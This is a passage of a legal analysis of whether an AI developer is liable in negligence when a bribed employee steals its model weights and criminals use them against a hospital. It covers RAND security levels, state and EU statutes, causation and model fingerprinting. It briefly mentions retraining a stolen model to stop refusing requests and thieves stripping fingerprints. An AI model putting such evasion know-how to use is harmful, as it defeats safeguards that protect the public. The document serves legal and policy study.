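Choi also suggests that a more lenient test might suit AI developers better. Doctors and lawyers are liable only if they depart from an established practice of their profession, and a doctor who follows a respectable minority school is not liable even if most colleagues disagree. Choi reasons that AI methods are changing quickly and experts do not agree on one right way to build a model. This argument is more persuasive for training a model than for guarding one. Companies have protected valuable files from employees for decades, and experts disagree much less about whether to restrict access to such files. Patients also choose their doctors,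 at least sometimes, whereas the hospital's patients had no dealings with the developer.

### RAND's levels as a yardstick

An industry's custom is hard to prove when its members keep their security arrangements secret. RAND's 2024 report gives lawyers and experts common terms by defining five security levels for model weights, each likely to stop attackers up to a certain strength.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should withstand | Rough resources for one operation |
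|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency's ordinary operation | A hundred experts, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state agency's highest-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion |

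RAND also proposed sets of measures that would roughly achieve each level. Many are mundane, such as keeping the weights in a few monitored places, cutting the number of people who can reach them, running a programme to detect disloyal employees, and hiring outsiders to attempt a theft. In its 2024 report, RAND judged SL5 out of reach at the time and expected that achieving it would take years of development and probably help from government security agencies.

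The levels suit a negligence case in that they describe security by the attacker it should stop, and a jury has to decide which attackers the developer should have expected. SL3 is meant to stop attackers like the bribed employee and the criminal group in the hospital case. If a reasonable developer would have met SL3 and this one had reached only SL2, the families could easily explain the breach of duty to a jury.

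But RAND did not write its security levels as a legal standard, and it called its benchmarks preliminary. The levels also don't specify which models need which protection. That depends on how much damage a thief could do with the model, so choosing a level first requires the Hand formula or something like it. No official body certifies that a company has reached SL3, and a company could adopt nearly all the recommended measures and still lose its weights because it neglected one. A judge would probably let experts on both sides use the levels as evidence, but tell the jurors to decide for themselves what was reasonable.

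### Using a developer's promises against it

Several developers have published policies on how they protect their weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to adopting RAND's scale. It recommends controls generally in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes types of control but doesn't name a RAND level.

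Anthropic's policy instead lists the attackers its security is meant to stop. When the company first applied its stricter security standard, in May 2025, the list included criminal groups and corporate spies but left out states that specifically target the company. A revision days earlier had also excluded sophisticated insiders, roughly employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic said at the time that it used two-person approval and was introducing limits on outgoing data. These are all companies' descriptions of their own aims, and they don't prove that a company aiming for SL3 has reached it.

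A claimant could use such a document to show that the developer foresaw theft and thought certain precautions practical. One developer's policy can also be evidence against another, since a developer will find it hard to call a measure unaffordable while a competitor is using it. If the developer broke its own policy, American courts will generally admit that as evidence of carelessness but not treat it as proof, because a company may promise more than the law requires. The families would find it much harder to sue for misrepresentation, because the patients had never read the policy or relied on it.

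The developer's open admission that its policy does not cover bribed insiders is harder to assess. The developer will say it was being honest about a risk nobody can eliminate, while the families will say the admission proves it knew of the gap and left it open. The admission cannot waive the rights of patients who never agreed to it, so a jury would still have to decide whether closing the gap was worth the cost.

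A developer that investigates its weaknesses and writes them down also creates evidence that its opponents can use in court. Ramakrishnan observes that a careful record can help a company prove reasonable care, but can also establish what the company knew and expose it to punitive damages, which courts add to punish conscious disregard of a serious risk. A company that thinks only of lawsuits may therefore prefer vague promises and few internal reviews. Legislation that requires developers to publish something limits this problem, though it does not require them to promise much.

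### Security duties in California, New York and the European Union

Breaking a safety statute can make a negligence case much easier to prove. In many American states, the violation can establish breach by itself (negligence per se) if the legislature meant to protect people like the claimant from this type of harm. Other states treat the violation as evidence for the jury to weigh. California courts presume that a defendant who broke the statute was negligent, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe compliance with a statute as usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

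California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover stolen weights. Their main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under SB 53, these developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", which would include a bribed employee. The New York State Senate's published text of the amended RAISE Act uses almost the same words.

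The EU's AI Act imposes the duty more directly, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code recommends measures such as background checks on employees who could access unreleased weights. It exempts any model less capable than one anybody can already download.

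| | What it requires for weights | Maximum penalty | Can victims sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security | $1 million per violation | No, only the Attorney General can seek the penalty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Almost the same as California, from January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No, the act says it creates no private right of action |
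| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Adequate cybersecurity, with details in a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not under the act itself; claims depend on national law |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut them to the present figures. In Ramakrishnan's example, even the basic regime costs ten times the maximum California penalty for one violation. A developer that considered only the fine might skip the precautions and pay it. The prospect of damages gives developers a much stronger reason to spend the money on security, if claimants can win them.

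Neither state's act prevents an ordinary negligence claim. Both provide that their duties add to those under other law and do not limit existing remedies. The families could therefore sue in negligence and cite the violation as proof of breach, though New York preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. In New York the developer would probably also object that such a suit lets victims enforce the act indirectly, when the legislature expressly refused them a right to sue. The objection has some force, but negligence per se does not usually depend on a right to sue under the statute. The claim is still for negligence, and the statute only helps define the care that was due.

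The acts' weakness is that neither sets a minimum level of security. A developer could publish a framework with mediocre protections, follow it exactly and still obey the law. The acts help a claimant mainly when the developer broke its own framework or lied about it. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

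A developer would also dispute whether the legislature considered this kind of harm. The frameworks exist to manage "catastrophic risk", which both acts define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. The hospital attack may not have done enough harm to qualify, and the criminals may have directed the model throughout. The families have a good argument that legislators did consider people injured with stolen weights, because both acts separately define a "critical safety incident" to include a theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. California requires the developer to report such an incident within 15 days, and New York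 within 72 hours.

The families may have trouble finding out what the framework promised, because developers can remove details from the published version to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets. But developers must keep the full version for five years, and a judge could order them to hand it over in a lawsuit.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments to New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, but the act takes effect only on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a developer whose weights are stolen before then could not have violated it. New York could later become stricter than California, because the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance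 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A detailed rule about access to weights would be far more useful to a claimant than a duty to publish a policy. But such a rule would be a regulation, and New York courts treat the breach of a regulation only as some evidence of negligence, whereas the breach of a state statute can be negligence per se.

In Europe, the possible fines are large enough to matter, and the Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026. It is less clear how an injured person could get compensation. The EU had planned a separate directive on liability for AI but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues mention. Some national laws have their own version of negligence per se. In Germany, for example, a person who breaks a law intended to protect others must compensate them for the resulting harm. Courts have yet to decide whether the AI Act's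 cybersecurity duty is meant to protect individual victims or only the public in general.

### If Congress overrides the states

Congress can preempt (override) state law, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it. Two proposals from 2026 would preempt state law. A bipartisan House draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and give developers a federal duty of care, according to a Reuters story relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators had not published a text as of September. Neither proposal appears to have become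 law by December 5, 2026.

The effect on the families would depend on the exact wording. A ban on laws that target AI development would most naturally cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act but not the general law of negligence, which also applies to other industries. Under such a ban, the families would lose the statutory presumption but could still show the jury whatever the developer had published. A broader clause could bar the whole claim. A federal duty of care might not replace what the families had lost. Stan describes a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and a court might not treat storing weights as part of design. Congress would also have to specify whether victims could sue over a breach of that duty.

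### An attacker nobody could have stopped

Reasonable care is harder to judge when the thief is a top foreign intelligence service. Suppose such a service spends years and hundreds of millions of dollars on stealing one model, and gets the weights even though the developer took every precaution it could reasonably afford.

On one view, a developer is not at fault for a theft that reasonable care would not have prevented. Under the Hand formula, reasonable care does not include a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this is a basic limit of negligence. As Ramakrishnan describes his argument, a court looks for a further precaution that the defendant should have taken, and if there was none, it cannot blame the defendant simply for engaging in the dangerous activity. Weil is writing about models whose dangerous behaviour nobody can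 predict or prevent, and he concludes that such cases need strict liability. His reasoning would apply equally to a theft that nobody could prevent.

Ramakrishnan disagrees about the law, arguing that a company can be negligent simply for choosing to do something it cannot do safely enough. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too dangerous for anyone to take. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid, a judge on what was then Britain's highest court, said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. On this view, a developer that knows it cannot keep a very dangerous model away from a hostile state should not build the model, or should not keep it.

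Both precedents need to be applied with care. In *Bolton*, the woman hit by a cricket ball in the road outside the ground lost because balls so rarely travelled that far. Ramakrishnan also uses the cases to discuss models that developers release or that malfunction. A company that sells a dangerous drug intends people to take it, whereas a developer that keeps its weights secret is trying to stop others from getting them. A comment to section 7 of the Third Restatement allows judges to find no duty when the only complaint is that a company made a product at all.

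The Hand formula can also cover the decision to build a model, if we treat not building it as one more precaution. The burden of that precaution is the value that the developer and the public would lose without the model. Suppose the model is worth $10 billion to society. In the earlier example, the expected harm remaining after the comprehensive regime was $200 million, so giving up the model would lose far more than it saved. But if a state were almost certain to steal the model, and a theft had a 10% chance of leading to the same $200 billion loss, the expected harm would be about $20 billion and building the model would be negligent. These numbers are also invented, and a judge may well think that a jury should not decide whether a technology should exist.

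A claimant would do better to attack a smaller decision. The developer could have delayed training until its security improved, left out a dangerous ability that customers did not need, kept fewer copies, or deleted a retired model that earned no money. Developers have reasons to keep old models, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of those it had publicly released. But an old model usually brings in less revenue than a current one, so a smaller risk is enough to make keeping it unreasonable. If the foreign service could have built or downloaded an equivalent model, even the argument for deletion is weak, because deletion would have prevented little harm.

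Two recent lawsuits raise the question of whether developers should be building these systems at all under present conditions. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze frontier development, citing cyberattacks and catastrophic risks, as Nagle (2026) reported in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*. Two days later, the California Department of Justice announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the state was suing OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A ruling in either case could show how willing judges are to call development itself careless, although neither suit was brought by someone seeking damages for harm done with stolen model weights.

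If the thief was a top state agency and the developer's security was otherwise good, most judges would probably excuse the developer, unless it knew that a theft was likely and how much damage the model could do, and failed to use a cheap way to reduce the danger. The hospital case is much less favourable to the defence, because the thief was an employee who took a bribe. It would make little difference if a foreign state had paid the bribe, because a rule that two people must approve access can stop a disloyal employee whoever is paying, at least if the second person is honest.

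## Proving that the theft, and the stolen model, caused the harm

Suppose the jury agrees that the developer should have required a second employee to approve access to the weights. The families have then proved breach, but they must still show that it was a but-for cause of the deaths. That means proving three facts:

- With reasonable security, the bribed employee would not have got the weights out.
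- The criminals used this model, or an altered copy of it, against the hospital.
- Without it, they would have done no harm, or less.

The civil standard of proof, more likely than not, means a probability above 50%. Suppose the jurors think there is an 80% chance that better security would have stopped the theft. If that is true, they think it 75% likely that the criminals used the stolen model, and if the criminals did use it, 70% likely that the harm would not have happened without it. Each probability is well above 50%, but the claim needs all three facts to be true, and the chance of that is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70, or 42%. Even if each probability were 79%, the chance of all three being true would be only about 49%.

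Courts rarely do this multiplication. Causation is a single element of the claim, so jurors should in principle combine the facts within it, but nobody checks whether they do. Most juries return a general verdict, which states who won and the amount but doesn't explain the findings. As Ramakrishnan notes, juries typically decide breach and causation together. Jurors probably compare the two sides' stories and choose the more believable one. The multiplication matters more to lawyers estimating a claim's settlement value, and it shows why a claimant with fairly good evidence on every point can still have a weak case.

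### Whether better security would have stopped the theft

The families must show that the careless aspect of the developer's conduct led to the harm, a requirement some scholars call tortious-aspect causation. They should therefore choose a complaint that fits this theft. Failing to check employees' backgrounds may have been careless, but a check would have found nothing on an employee with a clean record. The lack of a limit on outgoing data is a better complaint, unless the employee had the authority to raise such a limit. Requiring two-person approval would probably have prevented the theft too, though the developer may argue that colleagues approved such requests without reading them, or that whoever bribed one employee would have bribed a second.

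The more capable the thief, the harder it is to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the theft. Suppose a developer should have reached RAND's SL3 but had reached only SL2, and a top intelligence service stole the weights with an operation that would have beaten SL4. The developer was careless, but the theft would have succeeded even at SL3.

*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) helps claimants somewhat here. A navy hospital had mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her husband had to show that the overdose, and not merely the drug, caused her illness, because the drug might have harmed her even at the proper dose. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that the overdose was negligent because it made such injuries more likely. If "a mishap of that very sort did happen", a jury could find that the negligence caused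 it.

The reasoning fits the case of the bribed employee well. Leaving out a second approval is careless because it makes theft by an insider more likely, and an insider then stole the weights. A judge who followed Calabresi would probably let a jury decide whether the missing approval caused the theft, without proof of exactly how the second approver would have behaved.

### Whether the criminals used this model

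The model would be easiest to identify if police seized a computer with the weights on it. Experts could compare them with the developer's original weights, even if someone had retrained the model to stop refusing requests, because such retraining usually changes most of the weights only slightly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) calls direct tests of the weights effective, but only someone who has the weights can run them. Tests based on a model's answers are less reliable because the answers vary from one run to the next.

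Investigators may instead find the criminals' model still running and be able to send it questions. They can then look for a fingerprint, a pattern of answers that distinguishes one model and its altered copies from all others. Some fingerprints occur naturally. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested a method of this general kind on models that others had derived from five base models, by further training or by compressing the weights. Using answers alone, the method recognised more than 81% of the derived models and wrongly matched fewer than 1.5% of unrelated ones. When it could also use the probabilities that a model gave to possible next words, it recognised over 90%, with almost no false matches.

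Those rates are good, but how much a match proves depends on the other evidence. Suppose investigators test 100 models running on criminals' servers, only one of which comes from the stolen weights. With an 81% detection rate and a 1.5% false-match rate, they would expect about 0.8 true matches and 1.5 false ones, so a match is more likely to be false than true. If other evidence already gave a 50% chance that a particular server held the stolen model, a match would raise that to about 98%. A fingerprint match is therefore most useful to the families as support for a case they already have.

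A developer can also plant a fingerprint before a theft by training the model to give distinctive answers to secret questions. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), researchers further trained ten fingerprinted versions of each tested model on ordinary data. Nearly all the versions with three or seven billion weights kept the fingerprint, while the smallest models lost it slightly more often. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads a coded pattern over many answers, so investigators can still read it if some answers change. The pattern survived further training, compression and merging with other models, whereas merging destroyed several competing fingerprints.

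These experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and mostly changed them in ways that ordinary users would. A thief may instead try to remove the fingerprint. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found weaknesses common to whole families of fingerprints when the person running the model is hostile. A missing fingerprint is therefore poor evidence that the model came from somewhere else.

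In the hospital case, nobody has found the weights or a running copy. Investigators have only what the attackers left behind, such as commands, malicious code and perhaps a ransom note. A fingerprint test needs the model's answers to questions the examiner chose, but this material came from the criminals' own prompts. The criminals may also have edited the output or used several models. A similar style would not prove much about which model they used, because a rival's model distilled from the original would share it.

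Generated text alone may reveal little about the model that produced it. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that tried to identify the subject matter used to retrain a model. Using only generated text, the method got the subject right in 64% of 36 runs, with an uncertainty range of about 50% to 78%. Identifying the subject of the training data is also a different task from identifying the model. The Bridges family had a chemist who could match the residue to the company's explosives, but the hospital's patients may have nothing comparable.

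Proof that the theft and the stolen model caused the harm would have to come mostly from traditional kinds of evidence. The employee might confess and name the buyer, or investigators might find a payment, a message offering the model for sale, or a rental agreement for computers powerful enough to run it. The attack is also evidence if it needed skills that only two or three models had at the time and the criminals had no access to the others.

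### Who attacked the hospital

The families can sue the developer without naming the attackers. But if they can show who attacked the hospital, they may be able to connect that group to the bribed employee, which would make it much more believable that the group used the stolen weights. If the employee's contact sold copies to a dozen groups, identifying the attackers would still help, but less.

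Governments are often best placed to identify foreign hackers because they can intercept messages and recruit informants. They may announce who was responsible without publishing the evidence, to avoid revealing how they got it. Under the federal rules of evidence, a civil court can admit the factual findings of an official investigation unless they appear untrustworthy. A one-paragraph statement blaming a foreign group might be admissible under that rule, but it probably wouldn't identify the model the group used.

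If the families asked for the underlying intelligence, the government could refuse to provide it. The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for state secrets in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), where the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash wanted the air force's accident report. If a court accepts that disclosure would endanger national security, the claimant must do without the evidence, however badly the case needs it. The government can assert the privilege even in a lawsuit between private parties. The government could therefore be confident that a particular group used the stolen model while the families had no way to prove it.

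Evidence held abroad can also be hard to obtain. An American court may have no direct power over a server in another country, and a request through that country's authorities can take longer than the server's records last. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes gaps in evidence as a persistent disadvantage for people seeking compensation for harm from AI, and argues that liability systems built around national borders are increasingly inadequate for such harm.

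### What the criminals could have done without it

Even if the families prove that the criminals used the stolen model, the developer can argue that they would have carried out the attack without it. Criminals attacked hospitals long before they had AI. They could also have downloaded a published, or open-weight, model. If that would have served just as well, the theft made no difference to the harm.

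Several groups measured in 2026 how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks the models could complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also published by Epoch AI, compared hacking ability.

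| Source | Published in 2026 | What it compared | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability | 93 days |

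The relevant figures for the hospital are those for long hacking attacks. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results from its short tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders that a well-protected organisation would have.

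AISI also warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, soon came close. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete, working attacks on its own, as the first of those closed models had done five months before. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's measurements are consistent with their finding. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another test, from October, in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

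A court should consider the gap on the date of the attack, because the criminals could have used other models available by then. Suppose the developer released its model in January, the employee copied it in February, and a comparable open-weight model appeared in August. If the criminals attacked in April, they could not have downloaded a comparable model. If they waited until October, they could have used the open-weight model instead, and the families would probably lose on this point even though the security was just as bad. The months of delay in the hospital case therefore weaken the families' case here as well as on proximate cause.

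An average gap is only a rough guide to the gap on any particular day, because the gap grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka's figure of 93 days, for example, had been 64 a month earlier, when the leading open-weight model came out. *How far behind are open models?* raises a related difficulty about trends. If a closed model reaches some score in September and an open one reaches it four months later, that gap could belong to either date. A jury can avoid the problem by asking which models were available while the criminals were preparing and carrying out the attack, and testing those models on a similar task.

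Such a test may well favour the families. Two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in their ability to break into hospital networks. The published gaps are also measured from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the stolen model was unreleased, the thieves could have had a longer lead than any of the published gaps.

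The families can also rely on timing. Even if the criminals would have attacked with a free model in August, a patient who died in April would probably have gone home by then, so the theft was still a but-for cause of that death. The hospital's claim for its equipment is weaker, because a court might reduce the damages if a later attack would have ruined the same machines. If the criminals could have done part of the damage without the stolen model, and experts can separate that part, the developer should pay only for the rest.

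A court applying the ordinary but-for test would take into account an open-weight model that could have been used instead, even if nobody ran it. The claimants might also argue that this alternative is irrelevant, relying on cases about fires that merged. In 1920 the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld a verdict over a railway fire that had merged with another fire, although the other fire might have burned the property by itself. Courts have since accepted that each of two sufficient causes can count as a cause, because otherwise both wrongdoers would escape liability. But the argument is weak for an unused model, because both fires in those cases had actually burned.

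### How far courts ease the burden of proof

The Third Restatement observes that many courts are lenient about causation when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear, especially if the claimant has gathered all the evidence that could reasonably be found. A family that proved that the defendant's security was very poor could expect some benefit from this leniency. In a few cases, courts have gone further and made the defendant disprove causation.

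*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is the most useful of these cases for the hospital's patients. A father and his young son drowned in a California motel pool while nobody was watching. The motel had broken a law that required either a lifeguard or a sign saying there was none. Their family could not show how the two had drowned, or that a lifeguard would have saved them. The Supreme Court of California put the burden of proof on the motel, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness, so the motel's negligence had created the gap in the evidence. A developer that kept no record of who copied its weights is in much the same position.

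The same court allowed an even larger departure in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women had developed cancer or other conditions after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and decades later few of the women could say whose pills their mothers had taken. The court held that if a claimant sued companies responsible for a substantial share of the market, each had to pay in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

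Dividing liability by market share would work poorly after a theft. The DES makers had all sold the same dangerous drug, while the other models that the hospital's attackers might have used came from companies that may have done nothing wrong. Also, nobody knows how often criminals use each model. The case for sharing liability would be stronger if two developers had both carelessly lost their weights, the criminals had obtained both models, and nobody could tell which one they used. Courts have shifted the burden of proof to the defendants in similar situations since *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired toward a third and only one of them hit his eye.

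English courts have a comparable exception. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords let workers with a cancer caused by asbestos recover damages from employers who had increased their risk of the disease, although nobody could show which employer's asbestos had caused it. Later judges have kept the exception narrow, so families suing in England will probably have to prove causation in the ordinary way.

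Scholars disagree about whether American courts' flexibility is enough for AI. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his own work, lists the need to prove negligence as one of two main failings in current law. In Ramakrishnan's account of Weil's argument, a victim may be able to show that a developer tested its model too little, but not that more testing would have prevented the injury, because nobody can trace what happened inside the model. Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable. He also wants liability to play a large part in governing AI. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replied to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who had given liability a smaller role until proper regulation exists.

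Ramakrishnan answers that courts have repeatedly relaxed the requirements for proving causation when the normal rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants, most notably in asbestos cases. He expects judges to do the same when it is unclear whether a released model enabled an attack on critical infrastructure. He also suggests, more tentatively, that strict liability could lead judges to dismiss more cases, because it does not require proof that the defendant behaved badly. In his view, judges are lenient about causation partly because they have seen that proof.

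For stolen weights, Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about whether good security would have prevented the theft. Nobody has to understand how a model works to judge whether a second approval would have stopped an employee from copying it, and the leniency of *Zuchowicz* addresses much of the remaining doubt. But neither scholar's solution resolves the harder problems. Strict liability would excuse the families from proving that better security would have worked, but they would still have to show that the criminals used this model and that it made a difference. Leniency helps only somewhat more, because *Zuchowicz* presupposes that the expected kind of accident happened. Zuchowicz's husband had medical experts who testified that the drug caused her illness, whereas the families here may be unable to show that the attack involved the stolen model at all.

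### Why a developer might prefer not to know

The developer holds most of the evidence that would solve these problems. Its logs could show when the weights left, how, and through whose account. Its engineers could put a fingerprint in every important model, and if they used a different one for each copy, they could tell which copy the thief took. This evidence would help injured people win their lawsuits, so a company worried only about lawsuits has the same reason to avoid creating it as to avoid written safety reviews.

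Ramakrishnan describes the same incentive in connection with open-weight models. If criminals misuse a model through the developer's own service, its records may show what they did, but victims will struggle to prove which downloaded model an attacker ran. A developer can thus reduce its liability by choosing the riskier kind of release. Negligence law offsets this a little, because a jury may hold the riskier choice against the developer. After a theft, jurors may also think that a company without access logs was careless, but that won't help the families much if only those logs could have connected the theft to the attack.

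Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about records, arguing that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers thought the same of good governance records at nuclear plants. This is plausible for a developer with strong security, which could use its logs to show that an attack involved someone else's model. It is much less plausible for a developer whose logs would show an employee copying the weights unnoticed. Nuclear plants also have regulators who insist on records, so their operators can't choose to keep none. Developers also want logs to catch thieves, but that reason is weaker once the weights have been stolen and the developer is deciding whether to disclose the theft.

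Existing rules on missing evidence help only in some cases. In federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party had a duty to preserve them because it could see a lawsuit coming, and meant to keep them from its opponent. A developer that discovers the theft of a dangerous model should probably expect lawsuits from that day, so deleting the logs afterwards would be very risky. But the rule doesn't apply to logs that the developer never kept, or that its systems erased on schedule before anyone noticed the theft.

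Legislatures could require developers to keep access records for several years and to report every confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. California's law and New York's forthcoming one make a theft of weights reportable when it results in death or bodily injury, so the report comes too late to warn a hospital. These laws also leave out thefts whose consequences nobody has traced. With an earlier report, investigators would know what to look for while the evidence was fresh. The report would also help victims' families if a court could order the agency or the developer to disclose it.

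Courts could also extend the reasoning in *Haft* to records. If a reasonable developer would have kept logs and the defendant did not, a court could presume whatever the logs would probably have shown and let the defendant prove otherwise. Tran describes recent EU reforms and proposals, including the abandoned directive on AI liability, that similarly use rebuttable presumptions to ease claimants' burden of proof.

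A presumption of this kind needs limits, or a developer that lost one model could have to pay for every cyberattack whose origin nobody could establish. Missing access logs justify assuming that the theft happened in the way the families allege. They are a much weaker reason to assume that a particular criminal group used the model months later, because even perfect logs would not have recorded what happened to the copy after the theft. If the attack required abilities that no freely available model had on that date, a court could reasonably require the developer to disprove that the group used the stolen model. Otherwise, the court could reasonably leave the burden of proof on the families.

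## Why data-breach law protects the people in the data and not the thief's later victims

American courts hear many lawsuits about stolen computer files, most of them over personal data such as bank details and medical records. Lawyers for the dead patients' families would study these data-breach cases early on, because judges have already dealt with companies that had weak security and blamed a thief nobody could find. But the people who sue over a data breach are nearly always the people the stolen files describe, and the developer's weights do not describe the hospital's patients.

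### What a company owes the people in its files

People whose data is stolen from a company argue that the company owed them reasonable care in storing it, because the theft can expose them to fraud and they cannot guard the company's files themselves. In the leading case, hackers broke into the systems of UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital operator, and took the records of all 62,000 of its current and former employees. UPMC had required the employees to supply the information, which included Social Security numbers and bank details. Criminals used some of it to file false tax returns in the employees' names.

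In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived the employees' negligence claim over their stolen data. The trial judge had dismissed it, fearing hundreds of thousands of similar lawsuits, and an appeal court had agreed. The Supreme Court saw no need to create a new duty, because the general duty on anyone who creates a risk already applied. UPMC had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it on an internet-connected system without, the employees alleged, proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. The hackers' crime did not remove the duty, because weak security made this kind of theft foreseeable. The court had to assume that the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether UPMC had been careless. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2019), no state supreme court had formally recognised such a duty before.

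Other states have been slower. In Georgia, a labour department employee accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the personal details of 4,757 people to about 1,000 recipients. The state's supreme court rejected a claim over the disclosure in 2019 (Justia, *Georgia Department of Labor v. McConnell*). But in October 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals revived a suit against a medical practice, Urology of Greater Atlanta, over the theft of data on more than 79,000 patients and employees, Bloomberg Law (2025) reported. The plaintiffs said that their information had appeared for sale on the dark web. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes this as the first Georgia appellate decision to recognise a duty to protect personal data against foreseeable hacking. The court relied on the facts that the crime was foreseeable and that reasonable measures could have prevented it, both of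 which would also matter after a theft of weights.

### Suing over a risk

Many people whose data is stolen never suffer fraud. To sue in federal court, they need standing, which requires a real injury. The Supreme Court tightened this requirement in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, but had sent reports containing the alert to third parties for only 1,853 of them. According to the case archive Oyez, only those 1,853 had standing over the alerts, because a risk of future harm alone was not enough. A sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can still support a request for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something.

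Federal judges now look closely for signs that someone has misused the stolen data. In April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a suit by a user of Bitcoin Depot's cryptocurrency machines who alleged a significant risk of identity theft (Maatman, Bjork and Garippo, 2026, *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue*). State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, but some reach a similar result on other grounds. In 2012 the Oregon Supreme Court ruled against patients who sought the cost of monitoring their credit accounts for fraud after a thief took their records from a hospital employee's car. The court held that a threat of future harm is not damage for a negligence claim.

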